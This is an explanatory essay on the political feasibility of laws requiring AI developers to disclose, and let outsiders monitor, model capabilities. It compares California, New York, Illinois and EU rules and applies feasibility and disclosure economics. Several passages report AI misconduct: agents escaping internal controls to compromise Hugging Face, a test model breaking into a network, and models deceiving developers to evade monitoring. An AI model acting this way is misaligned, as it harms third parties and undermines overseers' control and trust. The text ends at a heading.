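# The political feasibility of mandatory disclosure and monitoring of AI capabilities

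## What would be disclosed or monitored, and what the law already requires

Mandatory disclosure and monitoring of AI capabilities means legally requiring the companies that train the most capable AI systems to tell outsiders what those systems can do and, in stronger versions, to let outsiders check. The outsiders may be the public, a government office, a hired auditor or, in the most ambitious proposals, another state. Governments could also bind themselves to the same rules, since they buy and use these systems and could build their own.

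For several years the largest developers published safety plans and test results voluntarily. In 2025 California's legislature found that some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, and it made part of the practice compulsory. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules, but the US federal government has no general requirement. Whether such rules can pass, last and work depends a good deal on how much they require, and "transparency" can mean anything from publishing a web page to admitting foreign inspectors.

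### Capability, disclosure, monitoring and verification

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model. Testers give the model a goal and a computer, and it breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human guidance.

Breaking into networks is now a known capability of that model. A capability is something a system can do under some set of conditions, whether or not anyone has used it yet. It differs from harm. In this case the test network belonged to the developer, so nobody has lost anything. A developer can also miss a capability if its tests are weak.

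Disclosure means the company tells the public or an authority about the result, for example in a confidential letter the next morning or in a paragraph of a launch document six months later. In both cases, the company writes the account and the reader has to trust it.

Monitoring means that someone other than the developer keeps watching. A letter about the test would not show what happened afterwards. The company might, for example, put the model to work on its own software. Such use inside the company is called internal deployment, and it often happens before the public knows that the model exists. An official with regular access to the records of that use would be monitoring it. Reports that the company writes about the same use would still be disclosure, however frequent they were.

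Verification is an outsider's check that a disclosure is true or that a promise is kept. For example, an outside team could rerun the break-in test to see whether it gets the same result, or an auditor could check whether the company kept the model off the open internet as promised. Verification can be done once, while monitoring can go on for years without any particular claim to confirm. Most laws in force today require disclosure, and only a few provide for verification or monitoring.

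### A range of measures

The table lists measures from lightest to heaviest, based on how much control the developer gives up over what outsiders see. The order is rough, because a candid incident report can hurt a company more than a perfunctory audit.

| Measure | Who learns what | When |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Anyone can read which dangers the developer tests for and what it promises to do about them | Before a given model exists, with updates |
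| Capability report at release | The public gets the developer's summary of its test results | On or before release day |
| Incident report | An authority learns that a model caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside its limits | Hours or days after discovery |
| Confidential report on unreleased models | An authority learns what the developer believes about models in internal use | On a schedule, such as every three months |
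| Independent audit | An auditor sees internal records and judges the developer's claims and practices; others see a summary | Usually once a year, looking back |
| Government test before release | Government testers find out for themselves what the model can do | Days or weeks before release |
| Continuous monitoring of computing, or by resident examiners | Officials see how much computing goes into training, or how staff develop and use models | As it happens |
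| Inspection by other states | Foreign inspectors learn whether a country is keeping to an agreed limit | On a schedule or at short notice, under a treaty |

In the example, the public would learn from a published plan that the company looks for hacking ability, but not that it had found any. A capability report would disclose the finding on release day, or never if the company kept the model for itself. An incident report might not be required, because the test hurt no one. A confidential report on unreleased models is the least burdensome measure that could inform an official of the finding while the model was still inside the company, but the official would learn only what the company had noticed and chosen to write down. The law would have to require a government test, or an audit that included hands-on testing, for anyone outside the company to discover the ability themselves.

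### What three American states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the model for the other two state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds and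 much of the same wording. They differ mainly in dates, deadlines and fines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In operation | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; safety plan and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
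| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours from such a belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

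All three laws require a large developer to publish and follow a safety plan, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". The plan must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how it weighs the results before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). If the company makes a material change to the plan, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and states how much outside evaluators were involved. A smaller frontier developer must publish a less detailed report, with information such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

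Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only cases in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

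The incident duty is narrower still. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- someone gains access to the model weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

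A developer that discovers hacking ability in a test has none of these to report. Even a real break-in at another company that injured no one and did far less than $1 billion of damage would probably fall outside the definition, unless the clause on deception applied. That clause is the only one of the four that does not depend on harm, and lawyers could argue over what counts as a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

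The finding could still reach the authorities, because large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The summaries are normally due every three months. In California the developer may set another reasonable schedule, while in New York the new office has to agree to one. American law goes no further than this in requiring disclosure about unreleased models. But the state receives only a summary of whatever assessment the company made, so a company that assessed little would have little to send, although it could then be in breach of its own published plan.

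The public sees less than the state does, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The states will publish only anonymised, aggregated accounts of incidents, starting with California's in January 2027. Developers may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

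SB 53 does little to verify what developers say. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, but it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to test a model or inspect a company. The law relies heavily on employees to report problems. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority, even if no harm has occurred. Enforcement also has a gap, because all frontier developers must report critical incidents, but the main penalty clause in each of the three states names only the large ones.

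New York's law was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first text in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final text cut these by nine-tenths but kept the shorter incident deadline. It also set up a specialised office inside the state's financial regulator that can write rules and is funded by large developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its owners and contacts. This is registration rather than licensing, since the company does not have to show that the model is safe.

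Illinois is the first state to make independent audits compulsory, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill had unusually broad support, with votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to unredacted material, but the company may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General and the state agency also get the redacted copy.

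Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a step from transparency to verification. That is fair, but the auditor only has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements, where it departed from them, and how good its internal controls are. The statute does not require the auditor to test the model. In the network example, the audit might reveal that the company had skipped a test it had promised in its plan, or had played down the result in its public report, but it would not require anyone to repeat the break-in.

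In Illinois, the registration and whistleblower duties begin in 2027 and the safety plan and audit requirements in 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's sections on incident reports and release-day reports give no later date, which suggests that they take effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. The firm also argues that the three states have together created a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models operate in all of them.

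California has also begun to organise a supply of AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. CIO Dive reported that SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. As described there, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. California statutes usually take effect on 1 January after they are signed, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so SB 813 would normally start in January 2027.

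### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further in several respects. It places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate smaller models as well. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will, which can be before release. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice describes one way to comply.

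*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compares the European rules with the American state bills. It concludes that no state law now in force is as broad as the European rules in the models, risks or kinds of harm it covers. For instance, the European rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the state laws do not. The Code also varies its deadlines for reporting incidents by severity.

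The duties for new models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts if the documents are insufficient, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the ceiling would be about $600 million, far more than the state fines. The Act does not require third-party evaluation, as CSIS points out, but it lets the Commission verify when it sees a reason to.

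### The gap in US federal law

Federal law has no equivalent. In a Reuters explainer of 16 September, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad requirement that AI developers publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour, alarming new capabilities or deceptive conduct that has not already caused concrete harm. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents had got past the company's internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

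Some older laws would apply to particular consequences of such an event. The best known is a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, which requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact on the business. The rule is designed to protect only shareholders. If an AI agent broke into a listed company's network, that company might have to file. The agent's developer would not have to file if it were privately held, or if it were listed but judged the incident immaterial to its own investors.

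Every state also has a law requiring companies to notify people affected by a breach of their personal data, and sometimes regulators. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, for example by concealing known weaknesses, and the Justice Department could try to apply fraud and computer-crime statutes. These federal powers allow the government to punish false statements and crimes, but they do not require companies to disclose information.

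The case this section began with remains uncovered. Merken and Scarcella report that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or trigger in industry-specific rules. SB 53 narrows that gap for the largest developers by requiring confidential summaries and release-day reports, but neither is due within a set time after the discovery.

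The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 added a framework under which companies may give the government early access to models, according to CSIS. No law requires companies to take part in the testing, the framework or the White House accord of September 2026.

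A bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act of 2026, would turn much of the state model into federal law. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the draft with the three state statutes. Developers would report critical incidents to CAISI within 15 days. The definition of an incident would no longer require harm, so a break-in that damaged nothing might count, but it omits models that deceive their developers. Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation every six months to judge both whether they had complied and whether their efforts to reduce risk were adequate, which is a more searching review than the Illinois audit. In exchange, the draft would suspend state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would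 be the statutes most exposed to this displacement of state law by federal law, known as preemption.

### Governments' own systems

These laws place very few duties on governments themselves. In New York and Illinois, only a "person" can be a frontier developer, and both states define a person as an individual, a business or another nongovernmental organisation. A federal laboratory or state agency that trained a model above the threshold would not have to produce a safety plan, report incidents or undergo an audit. SB 53 has no such definition in its AI chapter, though its heavier duties depend on gross revenues, a test written with companies in mind. All three laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. New York also exempts academic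 research at its universities, as well as Empire AI, a state-supported research computing consortium.

Most agencies will buy a model rather than train one, and buyers have no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license or host a model someone else developed are not frontier developers. The vendor still has obligations. Because a government customer is a third party, a developer that supplied an agency with a new or substantially modified model would in principle have to publish a release-day report on it, with redactions for national security. That report would not cover how the agency then used the model.

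The European definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a public body that put a general-purpose model on the market would have the same duties as a company. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An older California rule applies directly to the state's own agencies. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) notes that the Department of Technology had to draw up an inventory, by September 2024, of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy, or propose to. The inventory covers software that helps make decisions, and it does not require agencies to report what any frontier model they have can do.

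## What it means for a rule to be politically feasible

California requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, but no American law puts government examiners inside an AI company. People often explain the difference by saying that requiring examiners is not politically feasible. They may mean that too few legislators want the requirement, that a court would strike it down, that its sponsors would lose an election over it, or that nobody knows how to carry it out well.

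Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, argued that anyone who calls a proposal infeasible should be able to name the constraints that stand in its way. Skodvin (2007), in *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy*, quotes Majone's definition of a constraint as any feature of the environment that can affect a policy's results and that the policy maker does not control.

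Majone divided political constraints into three groups. Some come from a shortage of political resources, as when a senator has too few allies to get a disclosure bill out of committee. Others concern who bears a policy's burdens and who benefits, as when senators refuse to support a bill that may burden a large employer in their state. The rest come from institutions, such as the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills in the US Senate. Majone also distinguished actions that are infeasible from those that are politically damaging. For example, a governor who would lose donors by signing a bill can still sign it.

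### Hard and soft constraints

*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) proposes a categorical test and a comparative one, and *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) quotes both. Under the categorical test, an outcome is feasible for someone only if no hard constraint rules it out. Under the comparative test, one outcome is more feasible than another if someone who tries to bring it about is more likely to succeed, given the soft constraints.

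Hard constraints include logic and the laws of nature. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, adds limits that hold only for now or only for certain people, such as the absolute limit of a budget. A law that required developers to list everything a model could ever do would be infeasible for now, because no existing test can produce such a list. Other limits depend on who is acting. California, for example, cannot order an inspection of a data centre in China, but the Chinese government can.

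Soft constraints make success less likely without ruling it out. Company lobbying, a hostile committee chair and a president who dislikes regulation are soft constraints on a federal disclosure law, and people can weaken them over time. Most obstacles to AI disclosure are soft, so calling a disclosure rule "infeasible" usually means that it is unlikely at present.

Lawford-Smith writes the comparative idea as a conditional probability:

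SF(O) = P(O | max A)

One suggestion is to judge how feasible an outcome is by what would happen if someone who could bring it about took the best action open to them. To judge whether someone can break a window, for example, we would ask what happens if they throw a brick at it, not if they stare at it.

The formula assumes that the person in question tries. Otherwise a president could make a disclosure law infeasible by refusing to support it. Everyone else's reluctance counts as a soft constraint, so feasibility depends on who is trying. A federal disclosure law is far more feasible for a president, who can press his party for votes and then sign the bill, than for a senator who faces the president's opposition.

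*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* criticises this assumption because it leaves out what stops people from trying. Suppose every likely sponsor of a disclosure bill expects to face a well-funded opponent at the next election. They might all decline to introduce it, and a campaigner who had spent money on the bill because she heard it was feasible would have wasted it. A reasonable compromise is to assume effort only from people with realistic means, such as a governor or a committee chair, and to count everyone else's reluctance as an obstacle.

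### Desirability and technical possibility

A feasible rule may not be worth having. Legislators could easily require a one-page summary of each new model, but few people would learn much from it. Conversely, Lawford-Smith argues that an outcome with low feasibility can be worth pursuing if it would be good enough.

Political feasibility is also distinct from technical feasibility. Bank regulators already station examiners inside large banks, so officials know roughly how to do the same at an AI company, and the main obstacle is political. But a legislature can also pass a rule that nobody yet knows how to carry out. Hamlin points out that technical feasibility depends on what people know at the time. Space flight was infeasible in the early twentieth century, although physics allowed it. A complete inventory of a model's capabilities may be infeasible today for the same reason.

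### Four stages

Skodvin cites Webber's 1985 definition of feasibility as the relative likelihood that a proposal could be adopted and implemented so that it solves or eases the problem. An AI disclosure rule has to get through four stages to do that, and passing a law is only part of the task.

| Stage | What has to happen | How it could fail | Invented chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | The legislature passes the rule and the executive signs it | A governor vetoes the bill | 0.5 |
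| Survival in court | Judges uphold the rule | A court finds that it compels speech unlawfully | 0.7 |
| Funding | The legislature pays for staff who can read and check reports | The responsible office has no engineers | 0.6 |
| Compliance | Companies report candidly and on time | Companies file vague reports and nobody can tell | 0.6 |

The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Each is the chance that the rule gets through a stage, given that it got through the earlier ones. The rule has a 0.5 chance of being enacted, but its overall chance of working is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.13.

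If a disaster raised the chance of enactment to 0.9, the product would still be only about 0.23. Leaving enactment at 0.5 and raising each of the other three chances to 0.8 would give about 0.26. Careful drafting and a proper budget can therefore matter as much as a crisis. The chances also affect one another. A disaster may persuade legislators to fund inspectors, but it may also hurry them into a rule that judges strike down.

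The same arithmetic can compare a strong rule with a weak one. A duty to publish a safety plan might have chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, which multiply to about 0.58, making it more than four times as feasible as the rule in the table. A supporter who thought the stronger rule five times as valuable would still have a slight reason to prefer it, as long as defeat of the stronger rule did not reduce the weaker one's chances.

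### Why a popular rule can fail

Popularity helps mainly with getting a rule enacted, and often less than people expect. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the standard explanation. Members of a large group each gain little from a shared benefit and receive it whether or not they helped to win it, so most leave the work to others. A small group whose members each have a lot to lose is much easier to organise.

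A hypothetical disclosure rule might cost each of five AI companies $40 million and be worth $2 to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $500 million and the companies would lose $200 million, so the rule would be worth having. But each company would have good reason to spend several million dollars lobbying against it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to campaign for a $2 benefit.

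The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified regulation by how widely its costs and benefits are spread. He called the case with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits "entrepreneurial politics", because such a rule usually needs a skilled advocate to rouse an otherwise passive public, often with the help of a scandal or disaster. AI disclosure largely fits this category.

Concentrated interests do not always win. In Skodvin's account of Norway's tax on carbon dioxide emissions, energy-intensive industries on the mainland won an exemption, but offshore petroleum companies had to accept a rising tax through the 1990s, even though they mattered much more to the economy. She concludes that to win, an industry that opposes a policy also needs allies among the decision-makers whose votes settle the outcome.

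Governments can also offer an industry something in return for dropping its opposition. In 1975, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed returning some of the revenue from a pollution tax to the firms that lose from it, in a form that does not reward them for producing more. Preemption could play a similar role in AI policy, since a company might accept a federal disclosure law in exchange for relief from state laws. But two measures that are each achievable alone may not be achievable together, an issue Hamlin calls co-feasibility. Congress might be able to pass a federal disclosure law, or to leave the state laws intact, but not both.

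### Public opinion and the missing federal law

In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

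Other pollsters found similar views. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), published by Fox News in May, reported that nearly 8 in 10 registered voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included the question closest to disclosure, and 76% of respondents said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about AI, according to TechRadar.

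Yet Congress had passed no general disclosure law by early December. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described several bills and drafts circulating, some bipartisan, but reported no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law. Lawmakers had not agreed on preemption either.

The gap between opinion and law is also several years old. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it, while 14% opposed one. A think tank that favours caution commissioned the survey, so the exact figures should be read with some care, but later polls by others point the same way.

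These results fit Olson's and Wilson's account but do not prove it. A president who opposes regulation and a dispute over preemption could have stopped a federal law even if no company had lobbied. Illinois also needs explaining under this theory, because nobody in its House voted against mandatory audits although the cost falls on the same few companies.

The polls measure a general worry about AI, which does not point to any particular bill. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a pause, protection for jobs or an audit law. Neither party can count on a reward for acting, since about 4 in 10 respondents in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. Undisclosed capabilities also lack a local constituency like that of data centres, whose neighbours know what they stand to lose. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in exit polls that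 data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

Polls do not show a surge in concern after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. The questions and methods differ, so the lower figure does not show that concern fell. But if most people were already worried before the attack, a crisis may affect legislation mainly by changing what officials and companies are willing to do.

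### What California gave up to get a law

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, offer something close to a before-and-after comparison. The same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both bills. SB 1047 contained several requirements that SB 53 does not:

- a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm;
- a yearly audit by an outside auditor;
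- a duty to be able to shut a model down completely;
- a duty on operators of large computing clusters to check who was renting enough capacity to train such a model.

The deadline for reporting a safety incident also grew from 72 hours to 15 days.

Newsom gave a somewhat different reason for vetoing the first bill, SB 1047. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. But SB 53 also applies only to models above a very high computing threshold, and it omits the release ban and the audits. This suggests that the ban and the audits were a larger obstacle than the narrow coverage.

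*California's Disclosure Gambit*, an opinion piece from Stanford Law School, similarly calls the removal of the release ban a political choice rather than a technical one. It argues that disclosure creates work for companies but does not threaten their business models the way a ban would.

Newsom was the most important person to change sides. Anthropic also went from partial support for SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53. It had asked for amendments to SB 1047 and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not endorse SB 53.

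SB 53 had to be weakened considerably to pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that under the bill a company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy, and it has no duty to reduce a serious risk it finds. The group quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

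The concessions may not explain the whole change. In 2025, an expert report that Newsom commissioned found that evidence of some catastrophic risks had grown, which probably made a law easier to defend. It also called transparency alone insufficient and recommended independent verification, but SB 53 left audits optional.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that also barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the final text dropped that ban and lowered the fines. Audits, which California had given up, became acceptable in Illinois within two years. None of the three states has enacted the release ban.

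### The Senate's 99–1 vote

SB 53 might never have taken effect if Congress had passed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI models and systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium's supporters shortened it from ten years to five as a compromise, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a budget bill.

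Olson's theory might have predicted a closer vote, since AI companies had much to gain from the moratorium, but the states were organised too, and governors and attorneys general from both parties had campaigned to keep their powers. The vote is weak evidence of support for disclosure, because a senator could want to protect a state law on children's safety, or states' rights in general, without caring about AI companies' test results. Building a majority against a proposal is also easier than agreeing on a replacement, and the same Senate passed no federal disclosure rule.

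### What a crisis could change

These cases suggest that AI companies will not voluntarily disclose enough about their systems' capabilities, because they bear the disadvantages of disclosure while the public gets most of the benefit. Governments could compel them to disclose more but have reasons not to, such as fear of falling behind China. Even a government that wanted this information would find capabilities hard to monitor.

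A crisis can make companies more willing to disclose and governments more willing to compel them. This mainly makes a rule more likely to pass, and does not make hidden capabilities easier to find. If this is right, legislatures that act after an AI disaster will tend to require more than anyone can check. The argument would fail if companies regularly published damaging findings without pressure, or if crises also brought the money, skills and access needed for monitoring.

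## Why companies hold back what their models can do

One argument holds that disclosure laws are unnecessary because buyers draw conclusions from a company's silence. Two economists developed it in 1981, Sanford Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to buyers at no cost. If the seller says nothing, buyers suspect bad news and pay less.

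Suppose the quality of AI developers' models varies evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay for the quality they expect. If every developer stays silent, customers assume the average, 50. Every developer above 50 would then earn more by publishing its results. Once those developers have published, customers know that the silent ones are between 0 and 50, so they assume 25. Developers above 25 now publish too, and customers lower their estimate of the rest to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has no reason to publish.

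If AI developers behaved this way, a government would only need to punish false statements, because competition would lead developers to disclose everything. In practice, many developers leave a great deal undisclosed, and later economists explained why a sensible company might do so.

### When silence pays

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost of disclosing. Suppose publishing costs each developer 20, perhaps because rivals learn from the results. A developer of quality q that publishes ends up with q − 20. If all developers below some level t stay silent, customers value each of them at the average of that group, t/2. A developer exactly at t does equally well either way:

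t − 20 = t/2, so t = 40

Developers below 40 stay silent, and customers value them all at 20. A developer at 39 prefers silence, because publishing would leave it with 19 after the cost of 20. The threshold in this example is always twice the cost, so halving the cost to 10 would lower the threshold to 20. At a cost of 50, even the best developer would gain nothing by publishing.

Customers correctly estimate the average score of the companies that stay silent, but they cannot tell a company that scores 39 from one that scores 1. That average may be enough for a buyer, but an official who wants to know which company has the dangerous model needs to tell the companies apart.

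Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that companies may stay silent even when disclosure is free, if outsiders do not know whether a company has anything to report. Suppose that 100 of 900 developers have run no tests, while the other 800 know their own quality, which varies evenly from 0 to 100. In the stable outcome, the 200 tested developers below 25 stay silent. Their quality averages 12.5, while that of the 100 untested developers, who are also silent, averages 50. Outsiders cannot tell the two groups apart, so they judge every silent developer by the combined average of 25. A developer just above 25 therefore gains by publishing, and one just below does not. Two-thirds of the silent developers are concealing a poor result, but each can plausibly claim to have nothing to report.

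Dye took as given which companies had information, but AI developers decide how much to test their models. A law that required them to disclose test results but not to run tests would give them a reason to test less.

Unravelling also requires that buyers can check sellers' claims, or at least that sellers fear being caught in a lie. Outsiders can rarely repeat an AI developer's tests, so even a developer with good results may struggle to prove them.

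### What disclosure costs an AI developer

Companies' most obvious concern is what rivals could do with the information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) notes that details about how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or a new training run well before release. A public report that a company had shifted much of its computing to internal research could also prompt competitors to do the same.

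Disclosures can also help thieves and attackers. A detailed description of the software that watches for misuse shows an attacker what to avoid, and an announcement of exceptional hacking ability can show a foreign intelligence service which model is worth stealing. But companies can exaggerate this concern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 8 of 13 companies described how they protect their model weights, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers think companies can share this level of detail with little or no loss of security.

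Disclosure can also supply evidence for a lawsuit. A company that publishes a test showing that its model helps with cyberattacks has documented that it knew of the danger before anyone was hurt. An AI safety group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH. OpenAI said the suit was "completely without merit". Even a weak suit costs money and may force a company to hand over internal documents. Anthropic settled a copyright case over its training data for $1.5 billion, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such litigation discourages companies from revealing what data they use.

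If a company reports that its models work for days without supervision, regulators may also ask why. A company that assesses more also has more to include in the internal-risk summaries it must submit to the three states.

The share price is a newer worry for Anthropic, which became a listed company only in 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares first fell below their initial offering price on 24 November, in premarket trading. Axios had reported the same day that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared their companies' unreleased models. The report may have contributed to the fall, or it may have had nothing to do with it, since investors were also weighing news about Nvidia from the day before.

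These costs depend on who reads the disclosure. A confidential report to a government office would keep information from rivals, attackers and shareholders, but the office could still use it against the company. Confidentiality also removes the reward for disclosure in Grossman's and Milgrom's argument, because customers cannot credit a company for a report they never see. Few companies are therefore likely to send candid confidential reports unless the law requires it.

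### When an advertisement is also a liability

Developers do publish many test results, most of them flattering. High scores in mathematics or programming attract customers, investors and staff and reveal little about how the company achieved them, so a company with a strong result usually gains more than it loses by publishing it.

Developers have a harder time deciding what to disclose when an ability is dangerous. A bank that wants to find weaknesses in its own software will pay for a model that is good at breaking into networks. But an official can infer from the model's test scores that criminals or foreign governments might want it, and a plaintiff's lawyer can infer that the developer knew about the risk. A developer can respond by announcing the results that impress customers, such as the number of software flaws the model found, and saying less about how easily a user could attack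 someone else with it.

A model's hacking ability can lead to restrictions on who may use it, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and reported a large jump in hacking ability before releasing the model. Because of that ability, Anthropic gave access to only a handful of trusted organisations in early April 2026. On 12 June the US government barred it from releasing Mythos to foreigners on national security grounds, and lifted the bar on 30 June, according to an AFP report in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The publicity may not have caused the ban, since federal testers have access to Anthropic's models and could have discovered the ability themselves. But a rival that saw Anthropic lose its foreign customers for more than two weeks would have reason to play down its own model's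 hacking ability.

### What companies publish

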